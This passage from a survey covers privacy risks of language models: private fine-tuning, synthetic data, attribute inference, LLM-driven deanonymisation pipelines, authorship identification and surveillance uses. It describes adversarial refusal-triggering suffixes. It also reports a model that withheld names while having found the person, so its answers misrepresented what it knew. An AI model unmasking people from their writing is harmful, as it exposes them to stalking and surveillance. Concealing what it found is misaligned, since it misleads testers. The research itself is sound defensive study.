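Most developers who want differential privacy apply it only when they adapt a finished model to sensitive records. This takes far less data and computation than private pretraining, and the model keeps the general knowledge it gained in ordinary pretraining. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presents Google's software for companies to do this with their own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the approach to a model that suggests code to programmers.

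When a developer uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A hospital can truthfully say that it trained its model with differential privacy, even if the model can still reproduce a stranger's phone number from the web pages used in pretraining. McKenna and colleagues note that pretraining data often comes from the internet without people's explicit consent. Such data is "public" only in the sense that a developer could download it. The VaultGemma team warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

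*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well differentially private fine-tuning resists membership inference. It scored attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without differential privacy, the strongest attack was nearly perfect. At ε = 8, it averaged 0.78 on fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 on data that did not. In practice, the protection was stronger than the theoretical guarantee, which at ε = 8 permits an almost perfect attack.

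At ε = 0.1 the attack still averaged 0.64 and 0.61, although differential privacy caps the average score at about 0.525 for that budget. If the training was implemented correctly, something other than leakage must have raised the scores. The two sets of texts may have differed in some way, or reporting the attack settings that worked best may have inflated the results. Marek and colleagues conclude that data close to the pretraining data is at greater risk, but a difference of 0.05 is weak evidence when the scores exceed the cap by more than that for unexplained reasons.

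### Synthetic data

A hospital could instead train its model on artificial records that imitate the real ones. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it a dangerous misconception that such data is inherently private, since the model that generates it may copy real records. To address this, the hospital can train the generator with differential privacy. It can then share the generator's output and train any number of models on it without using more of the privacy budget. The accuracy problem remains, because a generator that learned little about rare diseases will produce few realistic records of them.

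Asking a language model to rewrite each record is easier but gives no privacy guarantee. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with other methods on 5,000 artificial patient records. The researchers added records for 100 invented patients, each taking a drug with a made-up name, and measured how strongly the fine-tuned models linked patient and drug. Removing names and addresses gave little protection because the drug name, which was not a standard identifier, stayed in the text. DP-SGD at ε = 8 leaked much less but made the model noticeably worse at predicting medical records. Rewriting with an instruction to replace anything rare or distinctive gave the best balance of privacy and performance.

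DP-SGD also protected patients whose records occurred 64 times, where the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection. Text may therefore stay private without a useful guarantee, but only a test can show whether it does.

The rewriting method has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. In the published example, the rewriting model replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false medical associations. In addition, the best protection came from GPT-5.5, a commercial model, and a hospital using it would normally have to send its patients' records to another company for rewriting.

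### Hiding data from whoever runs the computer

Cryptography, federated learning and protected hardware address a different risk. When the woman with the blood test asks a chatbot about her results, the company running it can normally read her question. These methods are meant to prevent that, or to let a company train on data it can't see.

Two cryptographic methods can keep a user's data hidden while it is processed, but neither is ready for everyday chatbots. With fully homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the question, the server computes on it without being able to read it, and only the user can decrypt the answer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) made this 49 to 67 times faster than two earlier systems on ordinary processors. On a graphics processor, it takes just under 100 seconds per token with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, so a 300-token answer would take about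 eight hours. Secure multiparty computation divides the work so that no single party sees the data, but it needs either a great deal of communication or an outside party that everyone trusts not to collude.

Protected hardware is much further along. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a server that keeps its memory hidden from the server's operator and lets outsiders check which program it is running. Apple, Google and Meta use these or similar environments to run language models for phone features that need more computing power than the phone has. The hardware has known weaknesses, and the companies differ in how much they let outsiders inspect.

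In federated learning, many devices train a shared model together. Originally each phone computed its own update and sent only that to the server, so the raw data never left the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that Google now uses for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only programs on a published list can decrypt it, inside protected hardware. Each phone checks the list before it uploads anything, and outside experts can read the programs.

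The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days for a Japanese model, compared with 8.5 million phones in 38 days for the old system. For English, it produced a model with a third of the previous privacy budget and no loss in typing speed. So far it has trained models of up to 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

None of these methods changes what a model learns. A model trained on the plumber's address in encrypted form or in sealed memory can memorise it just as well, and anyone who can query the model may be able to extract it. For this reason, Google's keyboard system also applies differential privacy inside the protected hardware. Its privacy unit is everything a phone contributes, so a password typed every day has the same protection as one typed once. A phrase that many different people type still counts once for each phone.

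## Testing what a system can find out about people, and its use for surveillance

A model can infer personal information about someone who does not appear in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". This is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, a manoeuvre particular to Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly inferred that the commuter was from there. Because the model relied on knowledge of Melbourne's traffic rather than data about the commuter, neither filtering the training data nor differential privacy would have prevented the inference.

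### Inferring facts that nobody stated

Attribute inference means deducing facts about a person, such as location or income, from material that does not state them. Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of it on language models. They spent about 112 hours labelling 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did so 95.2% of the time. It scored 97.8% on sex, 86.2% on location and 62.5% on income. The researchers estimated that using a model would cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers and take 1/240 of the time.

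GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy applies only to the facts that the researchers could label with some confidence. The study covered eight attributes for 520 Reddit users, or 4,160 possible facts. The researchers labeled 1,184 of these and tested the models on the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of. GPT-4 therefore got about 911 facts right, or 22% of the 4,160, in forums chosen because people tend to reveal personal details there. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were correct, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers, who could make the same mistakes as the model.

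*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used self-reported labels from 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames. The researchers removed comments that stated either directly. GPT-4o, using the 2023 approach, still inferred these two attributes with 92.1% success, though an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. The researchers' own system scored 84.6%, but it also traced each inference to particular posts, typically about 3% of what the person had written. From those posts alone, a model could recover the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of randomly chosen posts.

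### Putting a name to an account

A few inferred facts can be enough to identify someone. ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population, according to older research by Latanya Sweeney. Deanonymisation means using such clues to find a person's real identity or another of their accounts. Researchers measure an attacker's success by precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies.

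Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, first tested an AI agent that could search the web. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their profiles, and asked the agent who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Recall was therefore 67% (226 of 338) and precision was 90% (226 of 251). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

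For larger tests, the researchers split the work into four stages. In the extract stage, a model summarises what an account's posts reveal about its owner. The search stage narrows a large pool to the most similar candidates, and in the reason stage a model compares these and picks one or none. The calibrate stage ranks the matches by confidence, so that an attacker can act only on the most certain ones. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the method found 45.1% of the right accounts at 99% precision. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Searching without the reason stage found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model compare the candidates.

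### Why the success rates can mislead

To score such a test, researchers need to know who the users really are, and people who are serious about staying anonymous don't reveal this. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their identities. They probably also wrote more freely about their jobs and home towns than someone with a secret account would, which inflates recall. When Lermen and colleagues ran the same agent on 36 Reddit users who had posted their CVs for advice, it identified only 25%, because many of them wrote about generic software topics in their other posts.

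The researchers also split single Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves, so the test didn't rely on people who link their accounts. They matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision using only what people said about films. The rate was 3.1% for people who mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any one person's risk, which depends heavily on how much they post.

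Precision has a different problem. In the main tests every target had a match somewhere in the pool, but a real attacker may be looking for people who aren't there. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), which repeats the Netflix attack with AI agents, also guarantees exactly one correct match for each target. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for correcting this:

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

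Here π is the share of targets who have a match and r is the recall. Among targets with a match, w is the share for whom the attacker names the wrong person. Among those without a match, f is the share for whom the attacker names anyone.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 targets. It correctly identifies 50% of the targets who have a match (r), makes a wrong guess for 2% of them (w), and makes a wrong guess for 1% of the targets who have no match (f). If all 10,000 have a match, the attacker makes 5,000 correct guesses and 200 wrong ones, for a precision of 96%. If only 100 have a match, it makes 50 correct guesses and 2 wrong ones about those 100, and 99 wrong guesses about the other 9,900. Precision falls to 33%, even though r, w and f are unchanged.

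An attacker can raise precision again by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find at least 9% of those people at 90% precision. This result depends on the attack having made no wrong guesses on the roughly 5,000 accounts they tested that had no match. A single wrong guess would have pushed the calculated precision below 5%. Even with no mistakes in 5,000 tries, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,700, which would make precision roughly 1.5%. The attack may work when matches are this rare, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

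### Recognising an author from one text

The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author without searching. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates (*Frontier models need only one text*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released less than two months earlier.

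These models identify people whose other writing was probably in their training data. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. It identified the writers of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but only 13% in one for anthropology questions. Opus 5.5 identified the writers of none of the 91 short stories by authors unfamiliar to it. Conference reviewers are mostly published researchers, so the 55% would not apply to the general public. For people who write a lot online, though, the average understates the danger, because an attacker can ignore answers given with low confidence. When Fable 5.2 gave its confidence as 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

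The contents of the training data matter here too, because a model that had never seen the reviewer's published papers would have had much less to recognise. Web search offers a second way to identify people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this with 822 invented interviews based on real people's public web pages. The best agents with web search identified 47% to 48% of the people, while three models with freely downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without search.

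### Anonymising the text

Removing identifying details from text before publishing it gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deleted every place name, organisation, date and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring users' locations fell only from 86% to 55%. The tool would not remove a mention of a hook turn, which can suggest where someone lives but is not a place name.

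Wen and Li compared several kinds of editing on 143 interviews, each of which at least one system had identified before editing. The table gives the average success of 12 attacking systems.

| Change to the interview | People identified (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1 |
| Names and similar items masked | 62.0 |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9 |
| Identifying passages found by a trained model and redacted | 35.1 |
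| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2 |

Averages across systems understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one system that works. After masking, at least one of the 12 systems still succeeded on 85.3% of the 143 interviews. Adding false details made all 12 fail on 44 interviews, but some of the stronger models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also spoil an interview for research.

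*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a better method, which first identifies a post's purpose, then removes clues that don't serve it. Someone asking for advice about a divorce has to mention the marriage but not the city. On Reddit-style posts, the method cut an attacker's accuracy at inferring personal details from 65% to 35%, and the text scored 0.92 out of 1 for usefulness. The strongest competing method gave almost the same protection (36.5%) but scored only 0.79. On a second, synthetic dataset, the competing method protected better, cutting accuracy to 33% compared with 41%, so the main advance is in keeping the text usable. Location was much easier to hide than sex, which the attacker still guessed correctly 73% of the time.

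*Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two techniques. One rewrites the words that contribute most to an inference about the writer, which reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on synthetic comments from 71% to between 27% and 28%. The other adds a string of text to the end of a post that makes a model refuse to answer. Together they cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5% on several open models. Finding an effective string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, but some strings also worked on related models. An attacker who notices the string could presumably delete it, leaving only the protection from the rewriting.

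Most inferences rest on a few posts, so Khan and colleagues suggest that people with long posting histories find and edit those posts instead of rewriting everything. In their tests, removing the posts their system cited reduced successful inferences much more than removing random ones.

### Refusals, monitoring and not publishing

AI companies could train their models to refuse to infer personal details about people. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that refusal rates ranged from zero to 10.7% depending on the company. Many of the refusals at the company with the highest rate seemed to be reactions to sensitive topics such as domestic violence. Desai and colleagues report that models still rarely refuse to name an author.

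An explicit instruction to protect privacy cut the average success rate in Wen and Li's tests from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any change to the text did. But among the replies that withheld the name, 37% came from systems that had already found it during their search, and 58% still described the person in detail. One model never gave a name but had retrieved the right person in 62% of cases, so a tester who read only its final answers would score it as perfectly safe. Some models ignored the instruction, and an attacker who runs an open model can leave it out.

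Companies can also watch for misuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because their attack consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which ordinary customers also do. They see some promise in websites limiting bulk downloads and detecting automated scraping. These measures would make it harder to collect whole posting histories, but would do little for someone whose posts are already in circulation.

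Not publishing is the only defence here that removes all the evidence, but people's posts are what make online communities worth having. It also doesn't help with old posts, because existing models have already learned from them. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite new posts only partly hides the author, because the content still gives clues.

### What chatbots gather from their own users

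People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly, and ChatGPT can save these details as "memories" for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such entries from 80 users who had requested their own data under European law and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something; ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. Of all the entries, 28% contained personal data, 7% contained data in specially protected legal categories, such as health, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks.

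The percentages for content are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling. On a sample of 100 entries, it agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on the two legal categories, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The 96% comes from a search for words such as "remember" and "save", which would miss requests phrased differently. The participants were also regular users with at least 100 conversations each. Users can view and delete their memories if they know the memories exist.

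Other companies may receive the conversations as well. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested the websites of 42 chat services from the United States in May 2026 for *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They found that 21 sent the titles of conversations to third-party trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompts. Google and Meta received the most. This happens because many websites contain common tracking code that reads the title of each page, and a chat service typically generates that title by summarising the user's question. The code can therefore report a title such as "Worrying blood test results".

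The recipient could often tell whose conversation it was. Of the 21 services that leaked conversation titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and 15 of those sent both to the same company. A legal chatbot called AI Lawyer sent the title and the email address to Meta and ByteDance in a single request. Bekos and colleagues used default settings and accepted all cookie requests, so cautious users may reveal less. They traced what the services sent but couldn't establish what the recipients did with it. ChatGPT and Grok, two of the 21, removed the trackers involved before a follow-up experiment. Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over similar tracking.

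People can also disguise details in a prompt before sending it. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that replaces personal data in prompts with realistic substitutes. When its developers asked Claude to recover the originals, Claude failed in all 100 attempts. Disguising details may also make the model's answers worse. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B's benchmark scores fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points when names and similar details were disguised.

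### Surveillance by states and police

Companies have been documented tracking chatbot users, but there is less public evidence of similar practices by states. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use their method to unmask dissidents and journalists, but report no cases of this.

The clearest cases come from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned. In February 2025 the company described users, apparently in China, who had ChatGPT debug code and write what looked like sales pitches for a tool that monitors social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025 it reported on accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for tracking "high-risk" Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. In these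 cases people used a chatbot to plan or build surveillance systems, not to watch anyone directly. OpenAI can also see only what happens on its own service, so its reports would not cover a government that runs an open model on its own computers.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was starting AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, to find apparent supporters of Hamas. The next month, 404 Media and Wired reported that US police departments near the Mexican border were paying for AI-generated personas that talk to people online and gather intelligence on them. The targets included suspected traffickers, but material from the company selling the personas also mentioned political activists and student protesters. Neither report established how accurate the systems were.

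OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bind only its customers. They prohibit using the company's services to monitor or profile people's private information without their authorisation, or to carry out live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement.

EU data protection law can cover a conclusion that a model draws about someone. The law does not apply to purely personal activity, so a man who privately asks a chatbot where his former partner lives may fall outside it, though laws against stalking can still apply. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act does not specifically ban identifying people from what they write, and it exempts systems used exclusively for national security.
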